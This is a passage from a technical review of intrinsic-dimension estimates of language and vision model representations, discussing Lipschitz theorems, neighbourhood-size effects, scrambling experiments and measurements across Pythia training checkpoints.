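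The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is an especially clear example of the conflict with the measurements. It never moves two points farther apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Yet in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which studied two image classifiers, ReLU multiplied the estimated dimension by 1.16 on average, with a spread of 0.19.

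An estimate of intrinsic dimension can rise when the true dimension doesn't. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) calls a rise in the true dimension impossible for smooth manifolds, and offers stretched coordinates as an explanation for the rising estimate. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide. A point's nearest neighbour is typically about 5 units away, much more than the ribbon's width, so TwoNN returns a dimension of about 1. If a layer then divides the length by 10,000, the points fill a square and TwoNN returns about 2. The layer moved the points closer together but left the true dimension at 2.

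The rise is also a problem for the argument that underestimates preserve rankings. An estimate that depended only on the true dimension and increased with it could not rise while the true dimension stayed level or fell, so something else that varies between layers must affect the error.

Mixing different kinds of data doesn't explain the rise either. Photographs of dogs and aeroplanes, for instance, might lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions, but the proof deals with one point at a time, so it covers that case too. Schulte and Rügamer also ran TwoNN separately on each of seven image categories in ResNet-34, an image classifier, and the estimates within single categories rose as well.

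### Attention and the last token

Self-attention weighs other positions by products of their vectors, which can be arbitrarily long, so no single $L$ covers all possible inputs. Schulte and Rügamer note this exception and answer that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, so the theorem holds there. But the proof only needs a constant that works near one point, because it only uses tiny balls around that point. Such a constant always exists because the formula for attention is smooth.

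A more serious gap is that the theorem compares a layer's complete input, which in a language model means the vectors at all positions, with its output, while the cloud usually contains only the last token's vector from each text. If every text ends in the word "and", the last-token vectors are identical at the embedding layer (ignoring any information about position), so their dimension is 0. After one attention step, they differ because each now includes information from the rest of its text. If the vectors at earlier positions varied continuously along one direction, the last-token cloud could go from zero dimensions to one without violating the theorem, because that direction was already present in the full input.

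A rise in last-token estimates in language models doesn't by itself contradict the theorem, because each position draws on all earlier ones. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence but still treat the rise as a contradiction. Their second result rules out a true rise in language models, but not in their vision transformers, where they used the vector of a special marker that starts out the same for every image.

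### Texts form a countable set

The second result uses only the fact that text is discrete. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many texts of each length. All finite texts can therefore be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which makes them countable. A model with fixed weights computes one vector for each position in each text, so the vectors at any layer are also countable, and every countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of 0.

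The pointwise dimension is 0 too. Any text that can occur has some positive probability $c$. A ball around its vector contains at least that much probability at every radius, so

$$0 \le \frac{\log \mu(B(y,r))}{\log r} \le \frac{\log c}{\log r} \to 0.$$

The limit matters only at extremely small scales. For a text with a probability of $10^{-50}$, the upper bound is 10 at a radius of $10^{-5}$, 1 at a radius of $10^{-50}$, and 0.01 at a radius of $10^{-5000}$. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent the last two radii.

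Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images. Stored images are as countable as texts, since each has finitely many pixels with finitely many values, but Schulte and Rügamer regard this as a limitation of recording. In their view, light varies continuously and one image can blend smoothly into another, whereas nothing lies halfway between two words. Their distinction between images and text therefore rests on a judgement about what the data represent.

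The theorem about layers compares one layer with the next at fixed weights. At every checkpoint, it limits the dimension to that of the input, but the dimension can still change below that limit during training. An image network could squeeze its inputs onto a line early in training and spread them over a surface later, which would be a true rise in dimension. The second result rules this out for a language model, because the true dimension of its representations is 0 throughout training, including at step 0, when the weights are random. So neither changes in estimated ID over pretraining nor differences in it between two finished models can reflect differences in true dimension.

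The estimates still change with training. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found no peak across the layers of untrained models, and a much smaller one when trained models were given random text. It also reports a link between the peak's position and model quality. In checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the rise and fall was already visible early in training and persisted. Both theorems apply equally to trained and untrained networks, so they can't explain the difference. Training must alter some other property of the cloud that affects the estimates.

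### What the estimates follow

To look for that property, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They computed the GRIDE dimension of the last-token vectors at each layer, and it rose in the early layers of all three models.

The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much, in absolute terms, as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances lowers their ratio, which raises the estimated dimension. If a point's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, the ratio is 1.10, which on its own corresponds to a dimension of 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, a ratio of 1.05 and a dimension of 20.5. Doubling both gives 20 and 22, and the dimension stays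 at 10.5. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster than those to near ones, and the estimates declined a little.

Schulte and Rügamer then considered several possible causes:

- **Ambient dimension.** All three models have 4,096 coordinates at every layer, so this can't account for a change between layers.
- **Cosine similarity.** If the vectors for different prompts turned away from each other, the distances between them would grow. But the average similarity stayed fairly level across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.
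- **Vector length.** The average length grew over the layers, in a pattern much like that of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model adds the context of each prompt to the last token's vector and so moves different prompts into different regions.

Growth in vector length can explain why the distances grow, but not why the estimated dimension does. Multiplying every vector by the same number leaves all distance ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven. In the convolutional image networks, vector lengths mostly shrank over the layers, yet the estimates still rose before they fell.

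Spectral entropy matched the estimates better. Its exponential is the linear measure described earlier that uses variance shares. In all three language models, the entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell again later, much as the GRIDE estimates did. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed a similar match. No theorem prevents the entropy from rising, and it does rise in the ribbon example. At first, nearly all the variance lies along the ribbon's length, so the exponential of the entropy is about 1. After the layer shortens the ribbon, each direction has half the variance and the value is 2. TwoNN's estimate also rises from about 1 to 2.

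Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance spreads across straight directions. Their evidence is that the curves look alike, but two quantities that both rise and then fall will look alike even if they are barely related. The coiled hose also shows that neighbour distances and spectral entropy don't have to agree. Ansuini and colleagues reported that linear measures such as PCA did not reproduce their results in image networks. Part of that disagreement may come from the choice of linear measure.

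### Dimension at a finite scale

A researcher can measure how fast the number of hidden states grows with radius over the range of distances that the sample covers. This growth rate is well defined, and neither theorem applies to it, because both depend on the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. A newspaper photograph, for example, consists of separate dots of ink. If the dots were true points, their dimension would be 0, but the number of dots inside circles of a few millimetres grows with the square of the radius, so "two-dimensional" describes the picture well at that scale.

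*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced TwoNN, discusses points on a two-dimensional surface with a little noise in other directions. The relevant dimension is 2 at distances both ten and a hundred times the size of the noise. This stability makes the number meaningful, even though the dimension is higher at the smallest scales.

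Osman and colleagues, who cite Schulte and Rügamer's objection, found the peak in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B at all six neighbourhood sizes they tried. It appeared both when a text's neighbours all ended in the same word and when they ended in different words. They conclude that the peak is a genuine property of how the model arranges its representations. However, the estimated dimension can change a good deal with the neighbourhood size. At intermediate sizes, a second, sharper peak also appeared in the last layers, which they attribute to the change between same-word and different-word neighbours.

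Huang and colleagues reached a similar position by studying image networks. They accept the theorem and treat the curves as descriptions of geometry, not measurements of true dimension. Their modified DANCo, which avoids much of the underestimation in high dimensions, still gave a rise and fall in four convolutional networks, so underestimation alone doesn't create the pattern. The values were far less certain, since a version that takes account of the average angle between neighbours and one that allows for a mismatch in that angle differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the peak.

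Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement, that a new estimator's values should not rise over the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is reasonable for a method meant to recover the true dimension from a layer's complete output, but it would be a mistake for one meant to describe a point cloud at a finite scale, because shortening the ribbon really does make it look more two-dimensional. A study of training that uses ID in the finite-scale sense needs to state its neighbourhood size and sample, and keep both fixed across checkpoints.

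### Testing the manifold hypothesis

Many papers assume that the points lie on a smooth surface, though the finite-scale reading doesn't require it. The manifold hypothesis is that data such as images or hidden states lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks like flat $d$-dimensional space from close up, with $d$ much smaller than the number of coordinates. A sphere is a manifold, but two crossing sheets are not, because the area around any point where they cross doesn't look like a single flat sheet, even from close up.

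Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this hypothesis on the embedding tables of four models. Each table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Around each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius $r$ and plotted the count against $r$ on logarithmic axes. The slope of the plot is the local dimension. On a manifold that bends gently, the slope should stay constant up to a radius called the reach, which is small if the manifold bends sharply or passes close to itself. They rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly below the reach.

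They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the space is a "fiber bundle", which can have extra directions at small scales. In a narrow strip, for example, the slope is 2 for small circles and 1 for circles wider than the strip. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it can't rise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | One token in 1,000 | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
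|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 108 | 5 |

The fourth column matters because Robinson and colleagues used a significance level of 0.001. At that level, the test would reject about one token in a thousand by chance even if every neighbourhood were smooth, and the counts are not far above that. They describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing, but the counts suggest that the correction doesn't cover the whole vocabulary. If each p-value is multiplied by the number of tokens, a standard conservative correction, only seven tokens across the four models remain significant at the 5% level. Even "ember" in Mistral7B, the paper's main example of an irregular token, falls just short of significance.

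Still, at least one such token remains in each model, and one is enough to refute the claim that the whole table lies on a manifold with the assumed reach. Before any such correction, the weaker hypothesis failed at 19 tokens in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B. Several of the tokens involved, including "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, which Robinson and colleagues think may cause the irregularity. They chose the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and note that a more sharply curved manifold might not be rejected.

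An embedding table is also very different from a hidden state in layer 20. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities in the table carry through to the model's output for "generic" transformers, meaning almost all possible ones, given enough output tokens. With their small-radius estimates, 97 tokens would be enough for Mistral7B, while GPT2 and Llemma7B don't meet the proof's conditions. The proof doesn't show that any particular trained model is generic.

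Some later work assumes a manifold only locally. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth surface approximates the data within each small neighbourhood of related meanings, and considers this sufficient for estimating dimension. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) likewise takes Robinson and colleagues' result to count only against a single global manifold. Other papers replace the single surface with several pieces. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) models data as unions of manifolds, citing evidence that token embeddings have this structure. In *How to track your tangent space* (2026), a hidden state is a sum of a few concept vectors from a very large set. Texts that activate the same concepts lie on one flat piece, and pieces meet at sharp edges. If each concept contributes one direction, the local dimension is the number of active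 concepts.

If hidden states lie on pieces of different dimensions, a single ID for the whole cloud is an average over those pieces, and TwoNN uses the harmonic mean. Suppose half the texts lie on 5-dimensional pieces and half on 50-dimensional ones. TwoNN would return about 9, assuming that neighbours share a piece and that the estimates are otherwise accurate. If training moved half of the texts on 5-dimensional pieces to 50-dimensional ones, the estimate would rise to about 15, even though the dimension of each piece stayed the same.

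## Changing the text while the model stays fixed

A researcher can produce a similar shift in the average by choosing different texts, without changing the model. Experiments that vary the text and keep the weights fixed show which differences between models or checkpoints could come from the sample of texts, though they can't show what a model learned during training.

### From one final word to ten thousand

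Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, varying the number of distinct nouns that ended the passages. In the first dataset, every passage ended in the same noun. The other ten used between 25 and 10,000 nouns, with each noun in a dataset ending the same number of passages, from 400 for 25 nouns to one for 10,000. The preceding sentences varied in every dataset. They computed the GRIDE dimension of each dataset's last-token vectors at six neighbourhood sizes $k$, where $k$ is the rank of the farther neighbour and $k/2$ is the rank of the nearer one.

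At every size, the datasets fell into two groups, one with few nouns and a low ID, the other with many nouns and a high ID. Within the low group, datasets with fewer nouns had a higher ID. Within the high group, ID rose with the number of nouns until it levelled off. One dataset at each size fell in between, with a curve that started near the low group in the early layers and joined the high group by the last ones.

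The neighbourhood size determines which group a dataset belongs to. Going from 250 nouns to 500 lowers the ID at $k = 16$ and raises it at $k = 128$. Two researchers using the same model and passages could therefore rank these two datasets in opposite orders only because they chose different neighbourhood sizes.

### The N/k rule

The point at which the order reverses follows from counting neighbours. Suppose $N$ passages end in $n$ distinct words, with $m = N/n$ passages for each word. Vectors for the same word in different contexts tend to lie closer to each other than to vectors for other words. But each passage has only $m - 1$ others that end in its word, so there are three cases:

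- If $k < m$, both of the neighbours that GRIDE compares can end in the same word as the passage itself. The estimate then describes how the vector for one word varies with its context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime.
- If $k \ge m$ but $k/2 < m$, the nearer neighbour can still end in the same word, but the farther one can't.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must end in other words. The estimate then describes how different words lie relative to each other, which is the global regime.

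The change therefore begins at $k = m$, which means

$$n = \frac{N}{k},$$

and it is complete at $n = 2N/k$. For 10,000 passages and $k = 128$, it begins at 10,000/128, or about 78 words, and ends at about 156. The dataset with 50 nouns is below this range, the one with 100 is inside it and the one with 250 is above it. At each of the six sizes, exactly one of the eleven datasets falls inside the range, from 1,000 nouns at $k = 16$ down to 25 nouns at $k = 512$.

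If the rule is right, only the ratio $k/m$ should matter. Osman and colleagues plotted the ID against this ratio, and the curves for all six sizes fell onto one line, with no fitted parameters. The match was good in early, middle and late layers but somewhat noisier in the last. The change came at the predicted point in all eight models they tested, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It also appeared when they replaced GRIDE with the MLE, and when they mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives and other word classes. They did not test other languages or genres.

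Part of the rule follows from arithmetic, since a passage with only 99 other passages ending in the same word can't have a 128th neighbour among them. Osman and colleagues tested the claim that smaller neighbourhoods stay within one word by measuring the same-word fraction, the share of a passage's $m - 1$ nearest neighbours that end in its word. It was close to 1 in the early and middle layers but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers for the most varied datasets. This is still far above chance, but in those layers even a small neighbourhood includes passages ending in many other words.

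To explain why fewer nouns give a higher ID in the local regime, Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cluster of passages for one word captures more of the ways context can change that word's representation. The edge effect that lowers estimates on high-dimensional cubes may also contribute. With 50 nouns and $k = 128$, the neighbourhood includes 128 of the 199 other passages that end in the same noun, so it reaches the edge of the cluster. With 25 nouns, it includes only 128 of 399.

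Estimates inside the transition range are the hardest to interpret, because the distance ratio includes the gap between clusters. If the 128th neighbour is twice as far away as the 64th only because it belongs to the next cluster, GRIDE returns about 1, whatever the clusters' own dimension. When the clusters begin to mix in the last layers, the gap closes and the estimate can jump.

### Nouns and prepositions

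The rule explains why nouns had a higher ID than prepositions in natural text and a lower one after matching. Both comparisons used 10,000 passages per class and $k = 128$.

In natural text, an average of fewer than four passages ended in each of the 2,600 or more nouns. If the nouns were equally common, about 98% of a passage's 128 neighbours would have to end in a different noun from the passage itself. Each of the 43 or so prepositions ended about 233 passages on average, so all 128 neighbours could end in the same preposition as the passage, though the neighbourhoods of rare prepositions must have included other words. The comparison was therefore between how many different nouns were arranged and how single prepositions varied across contexts.

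After matching, every word had 400 passages, which put both classes in the local regime. The higher ID of prepositions therefore means that the vector for a single preposition varies in more ways across contexts than the vector for a single noun, not that prepositions as a class are more complex. Comparing how the words within each class are arranged relative to each other would require both samples to be in the global regime. With 43 prepositions and $k = 128$, this regime allows at most 64 passages per preposition, or about 2,750 in total.

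### Grammatical complexity with matched words

ID can still be informative about language if the texts are closely matched. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of artificial sentences to test whether a more complex construction has a higher ID. In one set, the sentences of a pair differed only in their conjunctions, as in "Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering" and "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering". The version with "that" nests one clause inside another, which linguists consider structurally more complex. The main experiment used five batches of 10,000 pairs of four-clause sentences and applied TwoNN to the last-token vectors in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

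The two versions had similar IDs in the early layers. From around the usual mid-layer peak onwards, the nested version had a clearly higher ID in all six models. The difference was usually smaller with three clauses, and slight or absent with two. Removing a single layer from a model also tended to change its next-word prediction more often for the nested sentences.

Vocabulary can't explain this result, because both sentences of a pair end in the same verb. The final verbs come from a list of 65, so each ends about 154 sentences in a batch, which is enough to keep TwoNN well inside the local regime for both versions. However, "babbling that the politicians are doubting" is strange English, and all six models assigned higher surprisal to the nested sentences. Their higher ID may partly reflect this oddness rather than their structure.

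In a second contrast, the ranking of the two datasets was less stable and depended on the layer, even with matched words and a fixed model and estimator. Psycholinguists have found that people have more trouble with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" than with "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder version had the higher ID before the mid-layer peak. After the peak the two curves merged, and in four of the six models the easier version ended up higher. Baroni and colleagues measured the vector of each sentence's last token, and they suggest that this happened because the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause.

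The third contrast used phrases such as "the playmate of the infant who lost their first tooth", where either person could have lost the tooth. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher ID than unambiguous ones. The final words in this set varied more than in the other two, which Baroni and colleagues caution may have shaped the overall curves. They also found that ID largely followed sentence length across their datasets. It was highest for ordinary passages of 100 words, lower for the 18-word sentences with four clauses, and lowest for the two sets with sentences of about 8 and 13 words. Differences in ID between constructions of different lengths could therefore reflect length rather than complexity.

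### Does scrambling raise or lower the dimension?

Scrambling a text destroys its grammar and most of its meaning but keeps its words. Two research groups scrambled texts and got opposite results.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* measured ID using the last token of many short texts. To make scrambled text, the researchers shuffled all the tokens of a corpus and then cut it into sequences of 20. With 10,000 sequences per cloud, the ID in the middle layers was lower for scrambled text than for ordinary text in all five models. The researchers took this as a sign that processing meaningful language expands the dimension.

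In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) instead built one cloud from all the tokens of a single text. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and kept the first 1,024 tokens of each. To scramble a text, they cut it into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and shuffled them. In Llama-3-8B, the more blocks they cut a sample text into, the higher its mid-layer peak rose. Full scrambling also raised the peak on average across all the texts, and two other estimators gave the same result. Replacing words with random ones while keeping the word order had a similar effect, visible even when only 10% of the words had changed.

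The opposite results seem to come from the kind of cloud measured. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both with the same model and corpus. Scrambling lowered the ID of the last-token cloud, for which they took 20 tokens from the middle of each of the 2,244 texts. It raised the ID of the all-token cloud, for which they used one text of 1,024 tokens. So the results can conflict without a difference in model or corpus, and both may be correct.

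The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the kind of cloud, because the two clouds also differed in context length. Tokens in the first had at most 20 tokens of context, while those in the second had up to 1,024. The design of *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models (2026)* could separate some of these factors, because it includes ordered and scrambled sequences of both 15 tokens and 500 to 600 tokens. The researchers scrambled each sequence by shuffling its words while keeping the full stop at the end. They examined the full stop, which is the same token in every sequence, and separately a token near the end that varies.

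It is also unclear why the two clouds respond differently. Viswanathan and colleagues cite evidence that representations with shared meaning have a lower ID, which would explain why the tokens of a coherent text have a lower ID than those of a scrambled one. They also write that last tokens from different texts share little meaning, and that this raises the ID of their cloud to around 40, compared with around 10 for a single text. But they explain why scrambling lowers the ID of last tokens by saying that scrambled texts share even less meaning, although in their other explanation less shared meaning raises the ID.

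The $N/k$ rule doesn't resolve this either. Scrambling leaves the number of points and the word frequencies almost unchanged, so the predicted transition stays where it was. Scrambling might change how tightly the vectors for one word cluster, which the same-word fraction would reveal. Another possibility is that the last token in ordinary text gathers information from a meaningful context, and different contexts spread the last-token vectors in many directions. Tokens within one ordinary text share much of that context, which would keep their vectors closer together. This would explain both results, but these experiments don't test it.

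The measurements so far support only claims about a particular kind of point cloud, so it is too strong to say that scrambled text is either simpler or more complex for the model.

### Surprisal and the dimension of a single text

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that texts with higher average surprisal had a higher ID. In OPT-6.7B, the Spearman correlation between surprisal and ID, estimated with TwoNN, was 0.69 across texts. The correlation was positive in all four models they tested and began in the early layers, long before the model produces its prediction. This agrees with their scrambling result, since scrambled text is harder to predict.

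*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) found instead that ID and prediction loss were essentially uncorrelated after controlling for text length. Its main estimator was the persistent homology dimension, which, in the version the paper describes, is computed from the total length of the shortest network connecting all the points. In $d$ dimensions, this length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$ for $n$ points, so faster growth indicates a higher dimension.

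They also argue theoretically that ID can't determine how uncertain a prediction is. Multiplying every final hidden state by the same number leaves the ID unchanged, but a large multiplier makes the model put nearly all its probability on one token, while one close to zero makes all tokens about equally likely. Any link between ID and uncertainty must therefore come from how trained models happen to behave.

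That argument doesn't rule out a strong correlation in practice. Length can't explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found either, because all their texts had 1,024 tokens and they averaged surprisal over tokens. The two studies also used different estimators, models and texts. The Pile has 22 sources, and if some of them are both repetitive and easy to predict, differences between sources could produce much of the correlation.

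Genre strongly affects the estimate. Pedashenko and colleagues reported average dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical sources, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedias, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion, forum posts and fiction. When they measured one set of human-written texts with six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the median rose only from 9.4 to 10.4, and it sometimes fell as the model got larger. Replacing scientific abstracts with short stories can therefore change the estimate more than making the model fifty times larger.

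Among human-written texts, those with a more varied vocabulary tended to have a higher ID, and those with more repetition between sentences a lower one. Measures of syntax were only weakly related to ID. These results fit those of Osman and colleagues. Most words in a text of a few hundred tokens appear only a few times, so even a small neighbourhood includes other words, and when it does, a larger vocabulary raises the ID.

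### A test of eight metrics

Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, tested whether such measurements describe the text at all. They distinguished generators, the models that wrote the texts, from testers, the models that read them and supplied the hidden states. Eight generators simplified scientific abstracts, invented abstracts from titles and rewrote film reviews, and six testers read the results. Each point cloud consisted of the hidden states of all the tokens in one text, and they averaged each metric over layers.

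Four of the eight metrics were ID estimators: the MLE, correlation dimension, MOM and MADA. The other four were effective rank, the share of variance along the strongest direction, the length of the average vector after scaling all vectors to length 1, and the Schatten norm. The average vector is long when the vectors point the same way. The Schatten norm adds up powers of the singular values and measures overall size rather than dimension.

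Text length had a large effect on several of the metrics. Human abstracts averaged 135 words, while abstracts invented from titles averaged 159 to 279, depending on the generator. On the invented abstracts, the Schatten norm and MOM had Spearman correlations above 0.7 with length. The Schatten norm, in its most familiar form, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the table of hidden states. A text with four times as many tokens produces a table with four times as many rows, so if the vectors are equally long, the norm is twice as large.

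Yusupov and colleagues removed the linear effect of text length and checked how much of each metric's variance still came from differences between generators. For the Schatten norm, MOM and MADA, most of that share disappeared. For effective rank, it fell only from 18% to 16%. Without this correction, the first three metrics would therefore mostly have ranked generators by the length of their texts.

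The measuring model mattered even more. On human-written text, differences between three testers accounted for 88 to 97% of the variance in the metrics. The metrics can still contain information about the text, because a large tester share doesn't imply that the testers rank texts differently. Suppose one tester gives three texts the values 8, 9 and 10, and another gives them 18, 19 and 20. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 14 add up to 154, and the difference between the testers accounts for 150 of that, or 97%. Yet both testers rank the texts in the same order.

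Rank correlations are more informative here. For abstracts invented from titles, one large tester's ranking of the generators correlated with the other testers' rankings at an average of 0.42 to 0.49 for correlation dimension, 0.48 to 0.69 for MOM and 0.20 to 0.30 for the Schatten norm. So the rankings depend on the tester, though less than a share of 97% suggests.

Whether an edit makes a text more or less complex by this measure can depend on the model. Pedashenko and colleagues replaced a fifth of the letters in their texts with lookalike characters from other alphabets. The estimated dimension rose from 8.7 to 9.5 with vectors from Gemma, but fell from 9.1 to 7.9 with vectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

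Yusupov and colleagues next asked whether the metrics track text quality. After they removed the effect of length, most correlations with standard text measures were below 0.3. The clearest remaining correlation was between two of the ID estimators, MOM and correlation dimension, and lexical diversity (the number of distinct words divided by the square root of the total). It was about 0.54 on abstracts generated from titles and weaker on the other tasks.

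The metrics do add some information beyond ordinary text statistics. Using only those statistics, including word count and lexical diversity, a classifier correctly identified which of six generators wrote an invented abstract 69% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Adding all eight metrics raised its accuracy to 78%. The Schatten norm gave the largest gain of any single metric, about 5 percentage points. Since the classifier already had the word count, the norm must have contributed something else, but nobody has identified what.

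A metric can therefore help tell generators apart without measuring quality or complexity. How well the metrics worked also depended on the tester. For separating human from generated text, the eight metrics together scored 0.95 with Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 with the similarly sized Gemma-7B. A larger tester wasn't always better, since a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 0.81.

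### What a fair comparison must hold constant

To compare two kinds of text, a researcher should use the same model, layer, kind of cloud, number of points and text length for both. For last-token clouds, both samples also need the same number of distinct final words, with matching frequencies. Using the same $k$ isn't enough, because the regime depends on $k/m$. If the vocabularies can't be matched, choosing $k$ so that both samples fall in the same regime helps, but vocabulary can still affect the ID within a regime.

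Comparing models requires the same texts, but the inputs still differ because models divide text into tokens differently. A limit of 1,024 tokens may cover more of a document in one model than in another. A passage may also end in a whole word for one model and in a fragment such as "ing" for another, which changes the number of distinct final tokens. It is safer to cut passages at the same word and count the distinct final tokens separately for each model.

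Checkpoints from one training run normally share a tokeniser, so researchers can use exactly the same input, layer and $k$ for all of them. But the way words cluster can still change with the weights. If the same-word fraction falls between two checkpoints, a higher ID may only mean that the neighbourhoods now include more other words. Researchers should therefore report that fraction alongside the ID at every checkpoint, and repeat the measurement with several values of $k$ and on a second sample with a different vocabulary. If the checkpoints rank differently on the two samples, the ranking depends on the text as well as the model.

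## A grammar of known complexity, measured across Pythia's training

Even when researchers measure every checkpoint on the same passages, they don't know how complex those passages are. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating sentences from an artificial grammar whose complexity they could set. They measured both the ID and the linear dimension of the same point clouds, in finished models and at checkpoints of Pythia.

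### The grammar

Every sentence has the same 17-word frame. "The" and "then" are fixed, and every other position takes a word from its own list of 50, such as professions, nationalities, animals or colours. Taking the first word from each list gives "The good American teacher feeds the big smooth red dog then hugs the lengthy acceptable Vietnamese banker". The sentences are grammatical but very unlikely to occur in the training data, so a model has to build their meaning from the words.

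In the plain version, a program fills each slot independently. In the other versions, it ties together the choices for $k$ neighbouring slots, with $k$ equal to 2, 3 or 4. When $k$ is 3, for example, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, but "strong French doctor" can't. Lee and colleagues count 12 slots, which gives 12 independent choices per sentence in the plain version and 6, 4 or 3 in the others. (The frame printed in the paper has 13 slots, so each of these counts may be one too low.) Coupling doesn't change how often any single word appears, so the four datasets differ only in how the words combine.

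A free choice among 50 words carries $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. By the paper's count, a sentence carries about 68 bits when $k$ is 1 and 17 bits when $k$ is 4.

Each of the four datasets also has a shuffled version, in which the words of every sentence are in random order. Shuffling increases the information needed to specify a sentence exactly. For example, 17 words, three of them "the", have about $6 \times 10^{13}$ possible orders, so specifying one takes up to 46 more bits.

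This makes eight datasets. Lee and colleagues generated 50,000 sentences for each and divided them into five samples of 10,000. They took the last token's vector from each sentence after every layer, then estimated the ID of each layer's vectors with TwoNN and their linear dimension with PCA, using a cutoff at 99% of the variance. They tested seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Results hardly varied between the five samples.

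In the finished models, both dimensions were highest for the plain version and fell as $k$ increased. The ID of coherent sentences dropped by about 25 between $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, although coupling removes only nine choices. These numbers need not match, because 50 words for professions don't lie along a single line in the model's space. We can therefore use the grammar to predict how the four datasets should rank, but not what value a perfect estimator would return. Lee and colleagues go further and suggest that sufficiently good models recover the degrees of freedom underlying the data.

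### Width and shuffling

The two metrics change very differently with the model's width, the number of coordinates in its vectors. The table gives the slopes of straight lines fitted across the seven Pythia sizes, after averaging each dimension over layers. The last row is for 16-word sequences from the Pile.

| Dataset | Change in PCA dimension per 1,000 extra coordinates | Change in TwoNN dimension per 1,000 extra coordinates |
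|---|---|---|
| Coherent, $k = 1$ | 460 | 2.3 |
| Coherent, $k = 4$ | 357 | −0.3 |
| Shuffled, $k = 1$ | 624 | 1.1 |
| Shuffled, $k = 4$ | 611 | 0.9 |
| The Pile | 812 | 1.7 |

The PCA dimension correlated with width at above 0.99 on every dataset. Ranking Pythia models by it therefore amounts to sorting them by width.

The ID stayed in the tens at every size, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it is robust to width. It is robust compared with PCA, but the slopes look small partly because they are measured per coordinate of width. On the plain coherent sentences, 4,000 extra coordinates correspond to about nine extra dimensions, which is a lot for a quantity in the tens. That slope was not statistically significant, but a test on seven models has little power, and the slopes for the Pile and for all the shuffled datasets were significant. A modest difference in ID between a narrow model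 and a wide one could therefore reflect only their widths.

Shuffling lowered the ID and raised the PCA dimension. The two metrics therefore rank a coherent dataset and its shuffled version in opposite orders at the same layer of the same model. Both measurements can be correct, as with the coiled hose.

The 160-million-parameter Pythia was an exception. In its middle layers, fewer than 50 components explained 99% of the variance on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues traced this to "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates with such large values that they account for almost all the variance. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% reduced the problem, but they stayed with 99% to keep the models comparable.

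The result also depends on the choice of linear measure. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, but declined to interpret it because it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. They reasoned correctly that a flat space containing the whole cloud can't have fewer dimensions than the cloud itself, but the participation ratio doesn't measure the dimension of such a space, because it gives little weight to directions with small variance. Here it corresponded to the number of components that hold 60 to 80% of the variance. The contrast they found is therefore between TwoNN and PCA with a high cutoff, and it may not extend to other linear measures. Spectral entropy, for example, rose and fell with the GRIDE dimension across the layers that Schulte and Rügamer studied.

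### Why the correlation with compressed size is near zero

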